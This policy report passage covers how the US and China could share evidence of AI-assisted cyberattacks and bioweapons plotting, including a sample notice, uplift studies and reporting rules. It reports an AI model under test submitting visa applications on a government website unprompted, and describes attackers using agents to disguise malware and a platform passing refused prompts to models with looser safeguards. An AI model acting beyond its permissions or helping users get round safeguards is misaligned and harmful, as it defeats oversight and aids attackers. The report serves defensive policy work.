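Indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion, are the easiest evidence to share. They include file fingerprints, internet addresses and domain names. A company can load them into its security software and start blocking matches within minutes, and they need not reveal who the victim was. Internet addresses become outdated first, sometimes within hours, because an attacker can rent another server. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. It always matches that exact file, but changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint.

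AI makes indicators become outdated faster. In one state-linked operation that Anthropic investigated, agents tested the attackers' malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products did not recognise it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on malware that uses a language model to disguise its own code while running. If an attacker generates fresh code for each victim, a fingerprint of the code used on the first victim will not protect the second. Sharing IP addresses can also lead defenders to block the wrong organisation. SiliconANGLE reports that in the six-hour password campaign, the agents worked from the first victim's cloud systems, so their traffic came from that victim's own addresses. Blocking those addresses would have blocked the victim.

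Old indicators are still worth sending because defenders can check past records for them. The FBI and CISA (the American cyber defence agency) included indicators from as far back as November 2023, along with others from May 2025, in an advisory on LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and other sensitive data. A company that found a match from 2023 would learn that it had missed an infection.

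A description of how an intruder got in, moved between machines and took data stays useful for longer than a list of addresses and files, because it shows defenders what behaviour to look for even after those have changed. Many investigators use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each attack method a name and number. Anthropic used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Since the catalogue is public, a government that cites a method from it gives away little about its own capabilities. Sharing exact instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw could give away more.

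The attackers in Anthropic's September cases mostly used the familiar methods of stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting devices that lacked the latest updates. AI has mainly changed the speed of attacks and the number of victims. A notice should therefore give the time between the steps of an attack, so that the recipient knows whether it has days or hours to respond. AI attack tools can also leave a recognisable pattern. Google found that for now they "trade stealth for velocity", as quoted by ETV Bharat, and leave traces that make them easier to detect, but it expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

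A malware sample is a copy of the attacker's program. Analysts can run it on an isolated computer, watch what it does and write a rule that recognises it and related programs. With ransomware, they may also find a way to unlock the victim's files. But the receiving government's hackers could reuse a working sample as a weapon, so the sender might first provide a fingerprint and a description, and share the sample only on request.

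A malware sample may stay useful for months, until the attackers change the program substantially. AI shortens that period and can leave the sample incomplete. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that uses Google's Gemini model to write code for the next stage of an attack. An analyst with only the original file does not have that code. But the malware needs a way to reach the model, and if the file contains an access key, the AI company can look up the account behind it.

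Account and payment traces include email addresses, login times, telephone numbers, card details and cryptocurrency addresses. Police can use them to look for a suspect, exchanges can freeze money, and an AI company can search for other accounts the same person opened. These traces are personal data, so sharing them raises legal questions that sharing file fingerprints usually does not. Some also stay useful longer than others. An attacker may abandon an email address the day a company closes the account, and hosting companies eventually delete their logs. Bitcoin payments stay on a public ledger indefinitely, though the recipient can move the money within minutes.

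AI accounts pose a further problem because the registered owner may be a victim. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran an entire campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing the traffic with the rightful owners' own. Owners may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. According to NTN24, Mandiant has handled thefts of AI access that led to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A government that shares the name on an AI account should say whether it has any other evidence against that person.

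Chan's proposed list also includes prompts and outputs, a newer kind of evidence. They can show what an attacker wanted, which steps the AI carried out and whom the attacker planned to hit next. A list of future victims is extremely valuable, but perhaps only for a few hours. The way an attacker phrases instructions may help an AI company recognise the same person for weeks or months.

These records reveal a model's abilities and its responses to dangerous requests, and can contain data stolen from victims. Anthropic's 2025 report illustrated the extortion case with simulated prompts and ransom notes, and replaced sensitive passages with short descriptions in brackets. A government could share a similar version and keep the original in case the recipient later needs it for a prosecution.

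Attackers may also split their work among different models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, and exploit_agent connected to both leading commercial models and models running locally. The only record of how the local models were used might be on the attacker's own server, where police would have to find it.

Governments will usually be least willing to share attackers' identities. A real name can lead to an arrest and stays useful for years, unlike an online alias, which an attacker can change at any time. AI agents have also made it harder to estimate how many people police should look for, because one person can use them to attack dozens of organisations.

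A case in Anthropic's September report shows why sharing suspects' names can be awkward. The company traced an operation to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group scanned the networks of foreign governments but, Anthropic says, concentrated its hands-on efforts on victims in China. The Chinese police would presumably like to know who attacked those victims. But the group also collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, and Anthropic calls the operation espionage. An American official who had the students' names could not be sure whether sending them to Beijing would help it catch criminals or warn it that someone had discovered its agents.

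### STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already have a common format for most technical evidence, Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX file describes each piece of evidence as an object of a fixed type, such as an indicator, a malware program, an attack pattern or a threat actor. Other objects record the relationships between them, such as which malware program an indicator points to. Each indicator has a date from which it is valid, and the sender can add an expiry date so that security software stops blocking an address after the attacker has stopped using it. The sender can also attach a confidence score from 0 to 100.

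The format would suit two governments that work in different languages because computers in Beijing and Washington would read each field the same way, though the contents could still be false. Version 2.1, released in 2021, has no standard object for a prompt or a model's answer. The two sides would have to agree on a custom extension, which the format allows, or describe that evidence in ordinary text.

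STIX objects can carry a label that tells the recipient how widely to pass them on. The usual labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
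- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Governments and regulators already put these labels on warnings. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is marked TLP:CLEAR because the agencies meant it for the public. ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, used the same label on a summary of Amazon research. The research found that a Russian-speaking attacker using AI had compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices (a brand of network firewall). The summary rates the severity as high, names the type of source and puts the indicators in a separate spreadsheet. Separating them makes sense for a notice between governments too, because a diplomat reading the summary doesn't need a long list of addresses.

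The Traffic Light Protocol relies on trust and has no legal force. It also depends on both sides agreeing where the recipient's organisation ends. If the FBI sent China's Ministry of Public Security a notice marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the recipient's organisation, it would be unclear whether the ministry could show it to Chinese intelligence. Notices from China to the FBI would raise the same doubt, because the FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency. Each notice should therefore carry a label and name the offices that may read it.

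### A sample notice

In this invented case, a ransomware gang enters a power company in Jiangsu, in eastern China, through two rented servers in Virginia. It locks the company's office computers and reaches a machine that engineers use to connect to the control network. The power supply has not failed. Chinese investigators have the damaged computers, but the server logs are in Virginia, and an American AI company has records of the AI account that the gang used. The Chinese side sends this notice:

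| Field | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Case 14, version 1 | A later version can correct this one. |
| Time | Sent at 09:40 UTC on 14 January 2027; facts as of 08:00 | The recipient can see how old the facts are. |
| Handling | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, for two named American offices, which may pass the necessary details to the hosting company and the AI company | The two companies hold the missing evidence. |
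| Event | Ransomware in a power company's office network; intruder has reached an engineering gateway | This establishes the danger without naming the company. |
| Harm | No loss of power so far; possible loss if the intruder reaches the controllers | The threat to an essential service justifies the notice. |
| Part played by AI | Malware obtained new code from an American model on each of 11 computers; confidence 70 out of 100 | The recipient can judge the claim and knows which company to ask. |
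| Indicators | Two server addresses and one domain name; valid until 21 January | The expiry date limits the risk of blocking a later, innocent customer. |
| Methods | Entry with a stolen employee password (ATT&CK method T1078), then encryption of files (T1486); four hours between them | Other utilities can look for the same behaviour. |
| Malware | Fingerprints of 11 versions; sample available to a named laboratory on request | The fingerprints can help to match files on the servers. |
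| Accounts and payment | AI access key found in the malware; Bitcoin address from the ransom note | The key may be stolen, so its owner is not yet a suspect. |
| Prompts and outputs | Summary only: the malware asked the model to rewrite it so that security software would not recognise it | The full text could help other criminals. |
| Identities | None; the gang's name in the ransom note is unconfirmed | Anyone can sign a ransom note with another gang's name. |
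| Request | Preserve both servers and their logs; ask the AI company whether the key is stolen and whether other utilities are targets; reply within 12 hours | The American side can act before anyone knows who the attackers are. |
| Withheld | Company name, network plan and make of control equipment | These details would help an attacker, and the American side does not need them for the request. |

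The Chinese side could send the indicators, methods and fingerprints as a STIX file, with the request in plain Chinese and English. The 11 fingerprints would do little to protect an American utility, because the malware changes on every computer. The description of the stolen password and the four-hour gap would help the utility more. The company in Jiangsu would probably benefit most from the notice's request to preserve the servers, which may hold the unlocking keys, as in the Ohio hospital example.

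If the American side finds that the AI key was stolen from a dental practice in Ohio in December, its reply should describe the practice as a victim. The Chinese side should then send version 2 with the same correction, so that later readers of the case don't mistake the practice for part of the gang.

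## What evidence to share about biological weapons development

The United States and China would have to share signs that somebody intends to make a biological weapon or is preparing to, such as questions put to an AI model or an attempt to buy DNA. They would want this warning before an attack because a contagious pathogen could reach several countries before doctors recognised the first cases. After a cyberattack, by contrast, investigators usually have a damaged machine to examine and some record of what the intruder did to it.

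These signs are ambiguous, since most people who ask about dangerous viruses are scientists, doctors or students with good reasons. Sharing them can also be dangerous, because a full record of how one plotter tried to make a pathogen would help the next plotter, or a government that wanted such a weapon.

### Whether anyone has tried it with AI

No public case appears to show a non-state actor getting meaningful help from AI in a biological plot. Extremists have used chatbots before other kinds of violence. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, and describes none of them as biological. The lack of public biological cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because police may keep a foiled plot secret and AI companies miss some misuse, as they do with cyberattacks.

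The first claims of AI assistance may well come from ricin cases, and officials should treat them carefully. Ricin is a poison extracted from castor beans, and people were making it long before chatbots existed. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) describes an Ohio man who was arrested in 2011 over a coffee can of ricin and admitted he had made it ten years earlier. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury recently indicted another Ohio man over ricin. It does not mention AI, and the charges are unproven. Finding chatbot questions about ricin on a suspect's phone would not show that the suspect had needed the chatbot. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so most such cases would have no connection to the other country.

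The closest published evidence comes from Anthropic's September report, which describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists and that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes several of the cases. In one, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

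In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models. The company judged that the weaker models gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. A third case involved a state-associated laboratory's grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

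None of these is clearly a case of misuse by a non-state actor. If a scientist is working for a foreign military institute, an American official would probably treat the discovery as intelligence about that country and not warn its government. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and that their researchers should not have access to such capable models. China denies having a biological weapons programme. An American official who shared Weber's view would hesitate to send China any technical detail about a pathogen, even to stop a terrorist.

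### How much AI helps

How urgently the governments need to share such cases depends partly on uplift, meaning how much AI helps people develop biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift, a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. About half could use the internet but not AI, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which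 materials to choose.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of them reached all but one of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed, to 2.62.

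The main result is weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while a real plotter would have to find equipment and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices mostly lacked hands-on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone.

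AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for good or harm, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so novices were not getting the most out of them.

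AI may increase the danger more when its users have training. Anthropic's 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test in which 33 doctoral-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out in a laboratory. OpenAI's 2026 results are also mixed, with GPT-5.3-Codex scoring 43.8% on a test of fixing problems in laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%.

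In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They judged the quality of the models' advice, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what novices managed to do with such advice. Both findings could be right, because correct instructions are of limited use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. But the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates with a fixed timetable, and a determined plotter could practise for longer.

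Newer models have made the trial less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic said in September that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for today's models "we cannot make that same assurance" (quoted in The Western Journal, *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*).

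AI agents can also now choose specialised biology software and take the first steps in using it, according to tests of seven agents for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). This could lower the expertise a user needs, though the researchers called for further tests of whether agents can design anything dangerous. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not offer such capabilities for general use in its most capable model. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, or experts with any model.

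A notice should therefore describe the help the person received, such as general explanation, study design or data analysis, without judging how much that help increased the person's capabilities. If trained people gain the most from such help, the most dangerous users will also be the hardest to distinguish from legitimate scientists.

### What happens after a model refuses

How much help a plotter gets also depends on which model they choose. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a safety evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A lower refusal rate does not by itself show that the answers would have helped anybody make a weapon.

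Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the evaluation. Tests of its later model, Kimi K3, do not settle the matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, mainly covers hacking. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, also audited K3. On 6 August it invited Moonshot to respond, and it listed the response as pending.

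In the chikungunya case, the request reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. The platform passed rejected prompts to models with looser safeguards, so the user did not have to look for one. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator later regained access with new identities. A notice about a refused request could help another company look for the same person, but only if they used that company's own service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, the next sign of the plot might come from a DNA supplier.

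### Signals the governments could share

**Flagged AI accounts** can give the earliest warning, before a plotter has bought anything. A notice about one should say whether a person at the company has read the conversation or only an automated filter has flagged it, whether the model refused, and whether the user tried again elsewhere. Biological cases seldom contain an obvious threat. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon and more often seek specialised help with one step at a time (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

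**Refused synthesis orders** are orders for custom DNA or RNA that a supplier turns down after synthesis screening, which checks both the order and the customer. The supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and asks the customer to explain any match. In the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, O'Hanlon names such screening among the more promising ways to control biological risks.

The United States and China regulate purchases of biological materials and equipment differently. The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to federal research money, which don't cover private buyers who receive none. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.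 China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from buying or possessing them. But the law itself does not specify how suppliers should screen DNA orders. Some suppliers in both countries screen voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

A refusal may therefore mean different things in the two countries, or at two suppliers in the same country. One supplier may have found that an order closely matched a dangerous virus, while another may refuse all orders from private addresses. The notice should include the reason for the refusal and whether the customer had a chance to explain.

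**Equipment purchases** are weaker evidence, because breweries, hospitals and universities buy much of the same equipment that a weapons maker would. A purchase is more informative if the buyer gives a false address or employer, or has no plausible use for the goods. China's registration rule could give Chinese officials records of some purchases in China, while American officials would not have such records for similar purchases in the United States.

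**Disease surveillance** could reveal a release or a laboratory accident that earlier checks had missed. Doctors might report an illness far from where it normally occurs, or several patients with no common source of infection. In the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, Qi offers public health warning networks as a partial model for AI because they link governments, laboratories and private organisations. A direct exchange might be more useful now that the United States has left the World Health Organization. But most unusual outbreaks have natural causes, and the quarrel over the origins of COVID-19 has made questions about how an outbreak began politically sensitive. The first message should therefore report the symptoms, places and dates without suggesting an attack.

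According to Axios, RAND researchers want only legitimate scientists to have access to the biological datasets most useful for misuse. If data providers checked applicants' identities, they could become another source of warnings by reporting anyone who applied under a false name.

### Describing the danger without teaching it

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, writes that the danger can come from specific data, such as a genetic sequence or a working method, from a general idea without the details, or from a remark that draws attention to one possibility among many. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make.

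A notice can usually say that somebody sought a dangerous capability without explaining how it works. Anthropic did this in public. It named the chikungunya virus and the broad aims of the research, but withheld the techniques, institutions and countries. For a case like the invented Shanghai DNA order described earlier, an American notice to China might read:

> A user asked an AI model for help making an animal virus spread more easily between people. The model explained general biology but refused to give laboratory steps. The user then tried to order related DNA from a supplier in Shanghai. Please hold the order and check whether the customer works for a licensed laboratory.

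This wording makes clear what the Chinese authorities should do without giving readers a method to copy. It leaves out the prompts, the genetic sequence and any way the user found to bypass the model's safeguards. It also leaves out the virus's name, which the supplier can find from the order.

With so much left out, the recipient cannot judge whether the plan was realistic. A Chinese virologist who read the technical details might see at once that the user had misunderstood the biology and posed little danger. Each government could name a few specialists who may ask for more, and the sender could answer narrow questions without handing over the whole file. If a supplier needs to know what to look for, the notice could cite an entry on an existing official list of dangerous pathogens, which would reveal nothing new.

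The sender should withhold some details even when the recipient's specialists ask for them. A method for making a virus more contagious would be useful to a state weapons programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system that could reassure either side. The recipient can stop a parcel or question a customer without knowing the method.

### False alarms and the naming of suspects

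Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people when plotters are extremely rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning a biological attack. Its detector catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 other users. The company then looks for a second signal, such as a suspicious DNA order, found in half of the plotters and 1 in 1,000 other users. Assume for now that the two signals are independent, so an innocent user flagged by the detector is no more likely than other innocent users to place a suspicious order.

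| Group | Real plotters | Other people |
|---|---:|---:|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged, with the second signal | 4.5 on average | about 10 |

After the first check, only about 1 flagged person in 1,100 is a plotter. The rest are innocent, and many are probably biologists. If the American government sent all the names to Beijing, the Chinese police might question or detain these people, and Chinese intelligence would learn which scientists were using American models for sensitive work. A list from Beijing would create the same dangers for people in the United States. Either government would also soon learn to ignore such lists.

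The second signal cuts the list to about 15 people, so investigators could look into each of them. But roughly two in three would still be innocent, which is far too many to justify arrests. The second signal also removes more than half of the plotters from the list.

Real signals would probably be less independent than the illustration assumes. A virologist is more likely than most people both to ask an AI model about dangerous viruses and to order genes from those viruses. Suppose 1 in 10 of the innocent people flagged by the detector also placed a suspicious order. The second check would then leave about 1,000 innocent people instead of 10, and only about 1 in 220 of the people left would be a plotter. A better second signal would be something that legitimate scientists rarely do, such as lying about their employer.

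Anthropic's experience also suggests that narrowing the search may not be enough. According to The Western Journal, the company examined 30 days of activity it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It judged most to be ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had dangerous uses.

The two signals may also be in different countries. If an American company holds the flagged account and a Chinese supplier holds the order, neither government can combine them without sharing some information with the other. Sending the whole list of flagged users would expose thousands of innocent people. The American side should first have specialists review the conversations, then ask only about the few users whose conversations remain worrying. If it already knows of an order, it can give the order number and ask the supplier to confirm the customer's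 employer and address.

A government should normally share a person's name with the other only when a human has reviewed the evidence, there is specific evidence against that person, and the recipient needs the name to prevent serious harm. Privacy law may restrict sharing further. But the governments should not require two signals in every case, because an explicit threat can be enough. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* reports that in a recent Florida case unrelated to biology, Anthropic's automated systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and human reviewers contacted the police, who arrested her. If the threat had involved a pathogen and a supplier about to ship an order, waiting for a second signal could have been disastrous.

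If the check clears the customer, the recipient should promptly tell the sender. The sender should then correct its own records and tell the AI company, so that the customer's next order does not set off another international warning.

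## Getting the information from AI companies to each government

Private companies are the first to hold most of the evidence described so far. A government can pass on an attacker's prompts, or the account behind a suspicious DNA order, only if a company has recorded that information and handed it over. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information an incident channel would need. The information they could supply depends on where the model runs, and domestic law determines how much they must supply.

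### What a hosting company can see

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can record every request. It can store the prompts, the model's answers and any files the customer uploads, along with account and payment records.

If the customer is running an AI agent, these records can amount to a log of the crime. Suppose a criminal sets an agent to search a hospital's network. The model writes a command, and a program on the criminal's computer runs it and sends back the result so the model can choose the next step. The command and the result pass through the AI company's servers, including any passwords or patient files the agent has found. The company cannot see commands the criminal types by hand, or whether the hospital had to turn patients away.

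A model's developer may not know who the customer is. In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform, and many businesses use models through a cloud company's service. Some business contracts also prohibit the developer from keeping prompts. Even complete records don't help a government until a filter or an employee flags something in them.

### What disappears with an open-weight model

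Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer learns nothing more unless that person also uses the developer's own service. Another company may still hold some records, depending on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who knows the customer | Who can read the prompts and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's service | That company | That company |
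| Server rented from a cloud company | The cloud company | Usually only the attacker |
| Attacker's own computer | Nobody | Only the attacker, unless police seize the computer |

The website that supplied the model's files may have the attacker's internet address, but only among those of many other downloaders. The attacker can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

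In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The worm adapts its strategy as it spreads. Because the models run locally, no AI company would have a record of the prompts, but investigators could look for traces on the infected devices.

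In the March collection from CISS, Xiao suggests moving some safeguards to cloud companies and online platforms, and Sun suggests that cloud companies check the backgrounds of customers who train large models. These measures could help when an attacker rents a server, but they wouldn't reveal much about an attacker who already owns a powerful enough computer.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On that estimate, if an American company released a hosted model in January that could carry out a new kind of attack, an open-weight model could do the same between May and August. Until then, anyone who wants that ability has to use a hosted model and leave records with a company, but afterwards a careful attacker can avoid leaving records by running the open-weight model themselves.

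Governments therefore have only a few months in which company records are likely to cover most misuse of a new capability. The estimate concerns two models and only cyber tasks, so it may not apply to biology. Criminals would also switch to open-weight models gradually, because the largest ones need expensive hardware and many criminals will keep renting access. However, the most capable criminals may well switch first.

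Lee and Hedlin point to a framework from the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI that could lengthen this period. The framework would delay releasing the weights of riskier models. In some cases, a model would be available only through a hosted service while evaluators study it, and the host could keep records of misuse during that time.

### American reporting rules

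The main American and Chinese schemes differ in who must report and whether a customer's misuse counts. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does a customer's misuse count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in extreme cases |
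| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier AI developers, to the state | 72 hours | Only in extreme cases |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet final) | Victims, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Yes, but the AI company need not report it |
| White House accord | No reporting duty | None | No |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | AI developers, to federal officials | Immediately | Unclear |
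| China's incident reporting measures | Network operators, to regulators or police | One to four hours for most operators | Only if it harms the operator's own network |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services, to the authorities | No fixed number of hours | Yes, if it is illegal |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No binding duty | None | No |

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin say that two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Companies can still report voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it contacted the authorities about the ShinyHunters affiliates.

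State laws fill little of the gap. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois will have shorter reporting deadlines than California from the beginning of 2027 but use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. California's definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even then, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The AI company in the invented Ohio case would probably not have to report the ransomware gang, because a person was controlling the attack. The invented order for virus DNA in Shanghai would not qualify either, because nobody has been harmed yet.

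Even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, according to California officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities of the attack.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, takes the opposite approach by making victims report. CISA's rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. CISA missed its September target for publishing the final version and sent it for White House review on 1 October. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Covered organisations would have to keep records for two years, and CISA could subpoena those that failed to report, according to Poireault's *US: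 Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used an AI model, or which one. The Ohio hospital would tell CISA about its locked computers, while the AI company might know about the agent but have no duty to report it. Officials could write a good notice to Beijing only if somebody connected the hospital's report with the company's information.

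Two new federal bodies might help with that. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI misuse, including by transnational criminal organisations. The task force has FBI members and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Treasury's Project Gold Eagle could also gather information. Bessent called it a clearinghouse for lessons about resilience, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But neither appears to have the power to make AI companies report misuse.

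### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and measures to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That last promise may not cover a criminal who uses the tools to hack, because the user intends the hacking. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadline for doing so. The companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

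Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, the force told AI companies that disclosing incidents was a national security obligation. Anthropic had just revealed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. The force's statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). On 17 October the force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by about 1 February 2027.

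It is unclear whether the force wants reports about criminal customers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes its remit as broad, covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Federal guidance published on 16 October is voluntary and narrower. It covers only "uninstructed" actions by AI agents (*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, National Law Review), so it leaves out agents following a criminal's instructions.

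In November the force turned from threats to incentives. Officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, added that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, was still working on reporting protocols with the companies.

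Reports may need legal protection because a candid one can become evidence against its author. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as people trying to prevent another incident. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early reporting and specifying which data developers must preserve. But broad protection could excuse carelessness. Under the critical-infrastructure act's narrower protection, nobody can use a victim's report as evidence in court, but investigators can still establish the facts by other means.

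### Chinese reporting rules

On paper, AI companies in China have a clearer duty to report a customer's misuse than those in the United States. China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law to act against the user, keep the relevant records and inform the authorities. The authorities could therefore learn about a plot before any victim does.

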